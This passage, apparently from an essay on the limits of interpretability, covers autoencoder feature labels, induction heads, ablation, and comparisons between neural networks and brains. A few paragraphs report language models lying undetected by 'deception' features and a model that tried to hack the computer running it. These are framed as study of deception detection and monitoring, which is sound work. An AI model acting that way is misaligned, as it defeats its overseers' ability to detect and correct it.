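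Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee". It fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers then suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence that described five people at a funeral and stopped at "lowered the". The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, and the altered one used words such as "casket". A third feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on a camera's exposure setting. Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the examples are weak evidence of how common failures are.

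A label writer shown hundreds of coffee shops and no coffins cannot notice this kind of mistake. The examples depend on the collection of text, so the same component can appear to have different meanings in different collections. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which people looked at the sentences that most activated certain directions in the network. They saw very different meanings depending on the dataset. Scoring a label on new passages from the same dataset will not reveal the problem, because coffins will be just as rare in them.

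Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested without using labels whether features fire on every X. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar new ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

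To check whether the new passages were similar enough, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They called 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent for other passages that had activated the feature. So the features do seem to have gaps, but it is less certain how common they are, because Tian and colleagues had to discard almost four fifths of the features they sampled. Some were too rare to test, and others did not fire reliably even on shortened versions of their own examples.

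One known cause of gaps is that autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. If an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use one fewer by leaving the mathematics feature inactive when the text is about algebra. The label "mathematics" would fit every passage on which the feature fires, but a person who relied on it would miss all the algebra.

Kim and colleagues reported the most recent attempt to judge a whole set of labels in November 2026. Three interpretability researchers each examined the same 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2, a Google language model, with labels from three language models. They considered between 45 and 51 per cent of the features well explained. Most of the rest had no coherent pattern for a label to capture. A smaller group had a pattern that the labels missed, either in the spelling of the words or in the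 topic of the surrounding text. These totals are rough estimates, because each researcher assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the others. The researchers agreed closely on the overall share of good labels but much less on what was wrong with the bad ones. The total for features whose labels missed a spelling pattern was 70 for one researcher and 1,187 for another.

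### Good labels in random networks

If a good label showed that training had produced something worth understanding, an untrained network should not yield good labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each label, they gave a language model only the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and asked it whether the feature fired on those tokens.

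In the largest network, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped. In the smallest networks, random weights gave lower scores than trained weights. In a control, every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. The scores were then close to chance, which shows that the labelling procedure does not find patterns in noise.

The likely explanation is that a random network still receives the same vector for "river" every time the word appears, and random weights scramble this vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on "river", and the label "the word river" will be true and may even have perfect precision and recall. But the label describes a regularity in the input text, not something the network learned to do. The features from random networks did tend to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers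 responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the label scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that features from trained networks are meaningful, but they do not conclude that these features are meaningless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. When the team kept the directions close to their random starting values, the labels scored 0.87 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders.

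A label describes only when a feature fires, and the encoder in that experiment could still learn, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. When the team instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. Together, the two results suggest that label scores depend on something the autoencoder has learned about when to fire, but contain almost no information about whether its directions are the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

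They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders found. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A feature can therefore help to rebuild the activations without matching any single direction used to make them. This check isn't possible in real networks, where the true directions aren't known, and two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports one case in which only 30 per cent of the features were shared.

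### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an essay criticising colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts had. He called these names *wishful mnemonics*. Programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may fool other people, and most of all themselves, into thinking that the program understands something. McDermott advised them to call the loop G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He thought that the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

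In one of the autoencoders that Google published for its Gemma models, feature 14971 is automatically labeled "deception and betrayal". Others in the same collection are labeled "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". *The Secret Agenda* (2025) checked these features while language models played a game in which they lied. The features did not activate in most of the transcripts that contained lies. Only one of the features examined, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

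McDermott's programmers chose names before their programs had shown any ability, whereas the label "deception and betrayal" is at least based on examples. It may fairly summarize the passages on which feature 14971 fires, such as scenes of betrayal in novels. It is wishful, though, to infer what the model is doing from the topic of a text. A model can process a story about a liar without lying, and it can lie about its cards in a sentence that doesn't mention deceit. Someone who hears that researchers have found a "deception feature" will probably imagine a lie detector. That would require high recall, meaning that the feature fires on most lies, and nobody tested this when writing the label.

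*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that lie detection would be easy if a model had a feature that must activate whenever it deceives, whether the feature helps cause the deception or is only a side effect. A usable detector would also have to stay inactive when the model is honest. Such a feature may not exist. For example, a system that only looked up stored replies could give deceptive ones without any internal pattern that distinguishes them from the rest.

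Names can also mislead people about what a feature does later in the network. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic studied its model Claude Mythos Preview after the model had tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features with labels such as "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active at the time, and suppressing them made the model more aggressive. The blog attributes this to the features having been part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". Even if both labels were right about the topic, they did not show whether the features encouraged the behaviour or held it back.

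The usual reply is that a label was never meant as a conclusion. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt accepted that intuitions about components are essential for building understanding, but wanted researchers to turn them into specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Some researchers now say openly that their labels claim little. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, uses short labels as "anchors" to help readers follow its results, not as definitive names.

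The reply is a good one, because nobody could do this work with numbers alone. A person can search a catalogue for "deception" but would not think to look up feature 14971, and *The Secret Agenda* could choose which features to test only because they had labels. But the testing often does not happen. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions, partly because checking takes so much time and effort. A label is safer to use when it comes with its precision and recall and the kind of text they were measured on. A failed test can also lead to a better label. "References to coffee" was wrong, but "words containing coff" correctly predicts that the feature will fire on both a coffee shop and a coffin.

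## From a named component to a known computation

The label "words containing coff" predicts when a feature fires, but it gives no hint of what later layers do with that information. Hu and colleagues set out the inferences that lie between seeing such a feature and knowing a mechanism. Each one is a separate claim:

- Information is *decodable*, which a successful probe can show.
- The network *uses* the information if its later computation depends on it.
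- A component has a *causal role* if it performs a specific operation. This is more than *causal relevance*, which means only that changing the component changes the output.
- The roles have an *organisation*, a pattern in which some components depend on others.
- The organisation is *invariant* if it holds in other conditions and other networks.

Researchers can investigate these claims in any order, but their choice of measurement affects the results for all of them. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and score the output. Researchers also have to guess which kind of component to study. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to certain facts about a task and could still decode those facts from the remaining neurons. Someone who studied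 only the selective neurons would have missed that the information was spread across the whole group.

### The induction head

The circuit that continues repeated sequences is a good test case because researchers have studied it at each of these steps. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic. They found it in small language models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

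Suppose a model reads the first page of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" appears as three tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". Later the text reaches "Mrs Durs", and the model has to predict the next token. Two heads work together:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector for the first "ley" now also holds the information that "urs" came before.
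2. In the second layer, the *induction head* computes its keys from this copied information and its query from the current token, the second "urs". The query therefore matches the key at "ley".
3. The value at "ley" carries the token "ley" itself. The induction head adds it to the vector for the second "urs", which raises the logit of "ley".

A standard transformer needs two layers for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the vectors for "ley" and the second "urs" share no information at the start, so one head has to supply some shared information before another can match them.

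Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour, not by this wiring. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. Many models contain heads that pass the attention part of this test. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 3 per cent of the heads put at least 0.3 of their attention on the correct token, and some reached 0.98.

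### Decodable or used

If the account is right, a probe should be able to recover "urs" from the vector for "ley" after the first layer. Success on ordinary text would be weak evidence, because "urs" comes before "ley" so often in this novel that the probe could predict "urs" from "ley" alone, even if no head had copied anything. Testing on random tokens removes that shortcut, but the probe still cannot show whether any later head reads the copied information.

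As in artificial neural networks, a brain may not use all the information that researchers can decode from it. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what category of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change the information and check that the later computation changes as expected.

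*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, does this for a model with two layers of eight heads each. It measures the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. On text where copying tends to help, the loss was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213. The researchers then kept only the part of the induction heads' keys that came from what the previous-token head had copied from the token before, and took the rest of the keys from unrelated text. This restored 79 per cent of the lost performance, so the network uses the copied information, but it uses other information too.

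### What an ablation can hide

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to do better by using earlier text in the same prompt, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They studied 34 models and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning.

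Ablation can establish causal relevance, which many components can have at once. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in a model with 70 million weights, and a score for in-context copying fell by 1.41. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth lowered the score by 2.16. The larger drop does not mean that the MLP layer does the copying, because the layer may prepare information that the copying needs, or its removal may disrupt everything that comes after it.

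Neuroscientists have seen the second possibility in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. Suddenly silencing the region had disturbed other regions that could work without it. An experimenter who had only silenced the region briefly would have overestimated its role.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, the effect of another layer increased and made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this *self-repair* for single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they ablate the head, later parts of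 the network have made up 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair came from a step that rescales the final vector, because removing a head tends to shorten that vector and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

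*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposed a kind of component called a *counterweight*, which always subtracts a fixed share of whatever another component adds. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 40 per cent of whatever A adds, so together they add 3. When A is ablated, B has nothing to subtract, and the total falls to 0. Because the total drops by only 3 although A was adding 5, B seems to have made up the missing 2, but it followed the same rule throughout.

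A simple deletion cannot tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on in an emergency, so they turned the signal down in stages. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team set these neurons to their normal value (λ = 1), to a neutral value halfway between true and false (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and to points in between. Over this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

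contribution = baseline + γλ

A backup's contribution would stay level until the signal had dropped far enough and then rise, whereas a counterweight has a negative γ and its contribution changes steadily. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range.

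This is good evidence that much apparent repair is ordinary wiring, at least in this task. The team picked the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. Labeling neurons by their outputs can also mislead, since many of these neurons have outputs that look "truth-related" but in the normal model push against the correct verdict or have no measurable effect.

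To establish a causal role, researchers need a prediction that does not follow from rival roles. The induction head's proposed role is to copy whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. This predicts a different output for every random sequence, and the head produces the predicted outputs, which a head that had memorised common phrases would not do.

Even this role may be only part of what a head does. Olsson and colleagues looked at heads in a 13-billion-weight model that met their definition on random tokens. "Copies the next token" describes these heads correctly on that test, but it is too narrow for what they did elsewhere. On ordinary text, one helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language that should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on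 whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, though the words often differed.

### How the two heads fit together

You can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on each other. When mice plan a movement, activity in both halves of a region at the front of the brain predicts it. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which recordings of either half alone would not have revealed.

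The standard account of the induction circuit includes three claims about how the circuit is organised, one each for the induction head's query, key and value. The Alignment Forum post reports a test of these claims in which everything irrelevant under a given claim was replaced with activations from unrelated text. If the claim were complete, the model would perform as well as before.

| Claim about the induction heads | Performance restored |
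|---|---|
| The query depends only on the current token | 51% |
| The key depends only on what the previous-token head copied | 79% |
| The value depends only on the token at that position | 90% |
| All three together | 35% |

(The percentages are not true shares, and can fall below zero or exceed 100.) The three-step account is far from complete, even for a model with sixteen heads. For example, it omits that other first-layer heads alter each token's vector, and that the induction heads rely on these changes. It also omits that the induction heads respond to longer matches, so "D" and "urs" together give a stronger match than "urs" alone. Accounts that included such details restored 86 to 91 per cent. The 91 per cent version is less informative than the 86 per cent version, because it leaves several first-layer heads running unchanged without explaining what they contribute.

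A ranking of components by importance can miss how they work together. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their behaviour depends on the particular text. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, but the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom, because they attend one position back whatever the text is. Keeping only the top-ranked heads would therefore leave out half the circuit.

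### Does it hold in other networks?

Individual heads differ between networks, so anything that carries over must be more general. Olsson and colleagues tested one candidate by changing the architecture. Single-layer models normally show no sharp improvement in in-context learning during training. When the team let each key mix in information from the previous token, single-layer models also showed this improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. The essential ingredient seems to be a key that holds information about the previous token. Two layers of attention are the usual way to produce such a key.

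The number of induction heads also varies between models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate built-in part for copying. On a random sequence of 128 tokens, these models used 4 induction heads and copied better than ordinary models, which used 13 to 15. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still works on the same principle of matching and retrieving.

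Researchers still dispute how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the heads might account for most of it in models of any size. Their evidence in the larger models was that induction heads appear during the same short stretch of training in which more than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning develops. They warned that something else could cause both, such as the model first becoming able to combine layers.

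The dispute is partly about the term "in-context learning". Many researchers use it for *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt contains some worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose activations represent the task. Adding these activations to a run without examples can make the model perform the task. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. The two kinds of head are easy to confuse because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion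 weights reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. On Olsson's measure, however, induction heads mattered more in most of the models.

A mechanism could also be necessary during training and dispensable afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that induction heads help the model learn function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a model with a billion weights and ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying. After 5,000 steps the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Ignoring errors on the same number of random tokens made almost no difference. Yet at the end of training the two models did about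 equally well on 34 tasks that required more than copying, with 19.5 per cent correct against 20.6. When none of the worked examples shared the right answer, the model trained without copying did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1.

That model still had some weak induction heads, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind. Still, the result makes it unlikely that few-shot learning needs strong copying first. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens and is responsible for tasks such as translating words. This finding could preserve part of the original idea. When the researchers ablated the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. None of these experiments contradicts the narrow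 claim about copying, but the broad claim about in-context learning now depends on which heads and which kind of learning people mean.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

When nobody knows the right answer, it is hard to tell how far such methods can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor while the chip started up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

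An algorithm for finding types of brain cell grouped the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections. The groups made some sense, since one contained transistors that store values and two others mostly reversed signals. But the transistors are all of one physical type, and the groups did not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

Next they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning about brain damage, a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

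The experiment is sound, and the transistor is necessary for that game on that chip. But no transistor does anything specific to a game. This one may belong to a circuit that adds two binary digits, and *Donkey Kong* may just be the only game that depends on that circuit while starting up. The name doesn't describe the operation, its inputs or the parts that use the result, and it probably wouldn't help anyone predict what a fourth game needs. In Hu and colleagues' terms, removing the transistor establishes its causal relevance, but not the causal role that its name implies.

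Jonas and Kording also drew *tuning curves*, which neuroscientists use to show what a cell responds to. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. None of the five they show was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness, and the pattern probably arose because different stages of a game differ in both brightness and activity. They also summarised the whole chip's activity in a few patterns, one of which followed its clock and another its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

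An electrical engineering student would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control an arithmetic unit and a few small stores of data. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

The idea goes back to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer traces the radio's parts and draws a circuit diagram. Lazebnik's biologist removes a transistor from each of a hundred radios and reports that the one whose removal causes buzzing is necessary for normal sound. More experiments of this kind add boxes and arrows to a diagram, but nobody could build or repair a radio from it. Brown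 extends the story to neuroscientists studying a computer, one of whom finds a spot in the processor that is active for certain numbers and calls it a "number representation area".

### Cleaner experiments and known answers

Jonas and Kording partly answered their own criticism. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they thought they could have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had performed the same sum at every step. People who study neural networks can often arrange this kind of test. For example, repeated random tokens are almost useless as text, but they isolate one operation, which starting *Donkey Kong* does not.

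In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are a better testing ground than chips, partly because they have more in common with brains. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how they work. Researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and may prefer methods that find the tidy mechanisms they already had in mind. She proposes using a method to form a hypothesis, then testing it with new experiments on the same network. This guards against wishful analysis but, unlike comparison with a known answer, cannot reveal what the method has missed.

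Some recent checks do have known answers. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the artificial activations built from known directions, while language models did well at turning GPT-6 Astra's *Breakout* network back into code. Such checks are hard to design because a network built to follow a chosen algorithm may be much easier to read than one trained on data, and a trained network may not follow the algorithm its trainers expected.

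D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, used both kinds of network in a study from July 2026. They worked with artificial sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so a network has to infer it from the sequence itself. They wrote out by hand the weights of a two-layer network that does this. Its first layer copies each of the last few tokens forward, and its second layer compares the current context with every earlier one. An earlier context counts towards the prediction with the weight

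e^(sum of β over the positions that match)

where β sets how much a match at each position matters. Take a context of two tokens. Suppose that one earlier context matches at both positions and was followed by X, that five match at one position and were followed by Y, and that ten do not match at all and were followed by Z. If β is 2 for both positions, the weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for X, 5 × e² ≈ 36.9 for Y, and 10 for Z. The network gives X a probability of 54 per cent, Y 36 per cent and Z 10 per cent. If β is 5, X gets about 97 per cent.

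The textbook induction head, which finds an exact match and copies what came next, is the extreme case with a very large β. A lower β is often better, because exact matches are rare in short sequences and partial matches still provide some evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on the same task, including standard transformers, and found the attention patterns expected from the hand-built network. For one family of sequences, they could calculate the best possible predictions, and trained networks matched them when each sequence began with a marker token. These networks used the marker to give every token a small extra weight, so tokens that had not yet followed the current context still received some probability.

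## Whether comparisons with the brain give insight

Jonas and Kording borrowed the methods of neuroscience to study a chip, without supposing that the chip was a brain. With artificial neural networks, people often borrow more than methods. They say that the network itself works like a brain, and expect this to help explain it. The philosopher Mary Hesse described what such a comparison can do in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls, and she divided the comparison into three parts:

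- The *positive analogy* consists of the known likenesses. Molecules and balls both move and collide.
- The *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not.
- The *neutral analogy* consists of the properties that nobody has compared yet.

People can learn something new from the neutral analogy because it yields predictions. Physicists can assume that molecules bounce off the walls of a container as billiard balls bounce off a cushion, calculate how the pressure should change when the container shrinks, and then measure the actual change.

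Brains and artificial networks both consist of many units that combine weighted signals from other units, but the known differences are large. Brain cells send brief electrical pulses, while artificial neurons pass on numbers. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, adds that AI systems learn from vastly more data than any person encounters, by methods with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people do not. He therefore prefers to compare only the general form of learning, in which feedback on errors gradually improves performance. That comparison is general enough to hold despite most of the differences, but too general to give much insight into how a particular trained network computes its answers.

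Most research comparing neural networks with brains aims to explain the brain, and uses networks as models because they are easier to inspect. The comparison can also help explain a network, if something known about brains leads researchers to a mechanism in it.

### Four ways to be brain-like

Neural networks resemble the brain partly because engineers designed them to. In the mid-twentieth century David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simple cells* respond to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. *Complex cells* respond to a bar at a particular angle in any of several nearby places, probably because each receives signals from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a computer model, the Neocognitron, which led to today's *convolutional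 networks*. These networks apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, like copies of one simple cell. They then keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to exact position, like a complex cell.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, points out that features which designers put into a network cannot show that it computes as the visual system does. For that, the network has to match the brain in ways that nobody engineered. "Brain-like" can refer to a match of any of four kinds:

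- *Architecture*: the parts and connections have a similar arrangement.
- *Learned representations*: the same inputs produce similar patterns of activity. In a 2014 experiment that Lindsay describes, the last layer of an image network best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of object recognition. The layer before it best predicted an earlier area, called V4.
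- *Behaviour*: the system gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes. On a set of tests taken from research on human vision, convolutional networks resembled people about half of the time. Blur and noise usually harm their performance more than they harm people's.
- *Algorithm*: the system goes through the same steps.

A system can match the brain in one of these ways but not the others. The two-neuron network that computes a distance gives the same answers as a person who subtracts the smaller number from the larger, but the network subtracts each number from the other. Only a match in the algorithm would explain how a network computes what it does. The other three kinds of match can at most be evidence that the algorithms match.

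### Networks that keep track of position

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of which way it is facing by adding up its turns:

new heading = old heading + turning speed × time

Neuroscientists explain this ability with a *ring attractor*. For example, eight neurons can be arranged in a circle, one for every 45 degrees. Each excites its neighbours and inhibits the neurons further away, so a single bump of activity forms and stays in place, even when no signal arrives. The bump's position stores the heading. When the animal turns by 45 degrees, a signal moves the bump by one neuron. If noise distorts the bump, the connections restore its shape, but they do not return it to an earlier heading. Models of this kind are called *attractor networks* because their activity settles into one of a set of stable patterns.

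The review *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) reports that artificial networks trained to track position learn the same kind of attractor network that biologists have found in the brains of flies and mammals. Because the algorithms match, a researcher knows what to look for in a new network of this type. The weights should be positive between neurons with similar preferred headings and negative between the others. If the researcher moves the bump of activity by hand, it should stay in its new place. Both checks are easy to do on an artificial network.

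Whittington and Dorrell think that such matches occur because a task and a few biological details together rule out most other solutions. Two of these details are that brain cells cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing costs energy. To see how this could matter, suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, a and b, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one quantity, or the neurons could represent the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both arrangements hold the same information. To keep activity from falling below zero, the separate neurons must each add 1 to their value. The mixtures can fall as low as −√2, so they must each add √2. If the cost of activity is its average square, and the average square before the addition is 1/3, the totals are:

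- One quantity per neuron: 2 × (1/3 + 1) ≈ 2.7
- Mixtures: 2 × (1/3 + 2) ≈ 4.7

Representing two quantities, a and b, in separate neurons takes less activity than mixing them, but this depends on how they vary together. If a and b are never extreme at the same time, the mixtures do not fall as low and can take less activity than separate neurons. The argument also applies to artificial networks, because ReLU keeps activations from going below zero and training often penalises large values. Whittington and Dorrell cite experiments in which ReLU made artificial neurons more specialised and more like those in brains. So a fact about brains can help predict which networks will have neurons with a single meaning and which will have polysemantic ones.

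They also say that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Much of their evidence concerns navigation and planning, and they accept that nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses for vision, or often even the exact task it performs. Tracking a heading is simple enough to write as one line of arithmetic, and neuroscientists already had a precise model of how the brain does it. Few language model abilities have a biological counterpart that anyone understands so well.

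Neuroscience can help even where brains and artificial networks use different mechanisms. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend combining its experimental methods with Marr's levels. They apply the levels to deception by AI systems and find that most research has been on which parts of a model are involved, while few people have asked what would count as a lie for such a system and when it could tell one. They also warn that in biology, mapping all the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how the worm behaves.

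Some differences from the brain make neural networks easier to study. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers have full access to a network's activations and weights, and that those at different institutions can study exactly the same network, while every animal has its own brain. Because InceptionV1, an image network from Google, applies the same weights at every position in an image, its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

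### What brain-prediction scores measure

Much of the evidence that networks resemble brains comes from scores for how well their activity matches brain recordings. One common method is *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, and measure how different the responses to each pair of pictures are. With three pictures, the results might look like this:

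| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | Difference in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the brain area could be responding to shape while the network responds to the difference between fur and metal. The correlation would be high either way, because animals in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the fur. A picture of a car covered in fur would show whether the brain area and the network respond to different features. The other common method, which predicts each brain cell's activity from a weighted sum of the network's activations, has the same weakness.

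Very different networks can also score equally well on similarity to the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites several studies that found this, and adds that researchers usually infer brain-likeness from correlations and rarely test it by experiment. The networks may all share something that explains their scores. If so, researchers would have to find out what it is, and the scores would not be evidence that the brain uses the mechanisms that differ between the networks.

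It is also hard to know what counts as a high score. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose comparing a network's score with how well one animal's recordings predict another's. If one monkey's recordings predict another's with a score of 0.60, a network that scores 0.54 has reached 90 per cent of the highest score researchers could expect. Networks have come about this close on widely used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, but fall far short in part of the frontal cortex. To pass the proposed test, a network must differ from animals no more than animals differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal activity. The test sets a clear standard, but two networks with different mechanisms might both pass unless researchers choose a measure strict enough to distinguish them.

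Even a perfect score would connect a network to a brain that people do not understand. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe the worry that researchers are explaining one thing they do not understand in terms of another. (A DNN, or deep neural network, is one with many layers.) They separate two possible sources of confusion, which are how the network computes and how a statistical mapping turns its activations into predictions about brain cells. The worry is just as serious when researchers use the brain to explain the network, because knowing that a layer resembles V4 tells them little about the layer unless they know how V4 works.

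Colaço and colleagues allow that networks might explain something about the brain. Every model leaves things out, so they ask researchers to state which of a model's features they attribute to the brain. For example, a researcher might claim that the brain processes images in a similar series of stages, without claiming that it learns in the same way. An experiment can then count against one claim without counting against the others.

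### Bowers and his critics

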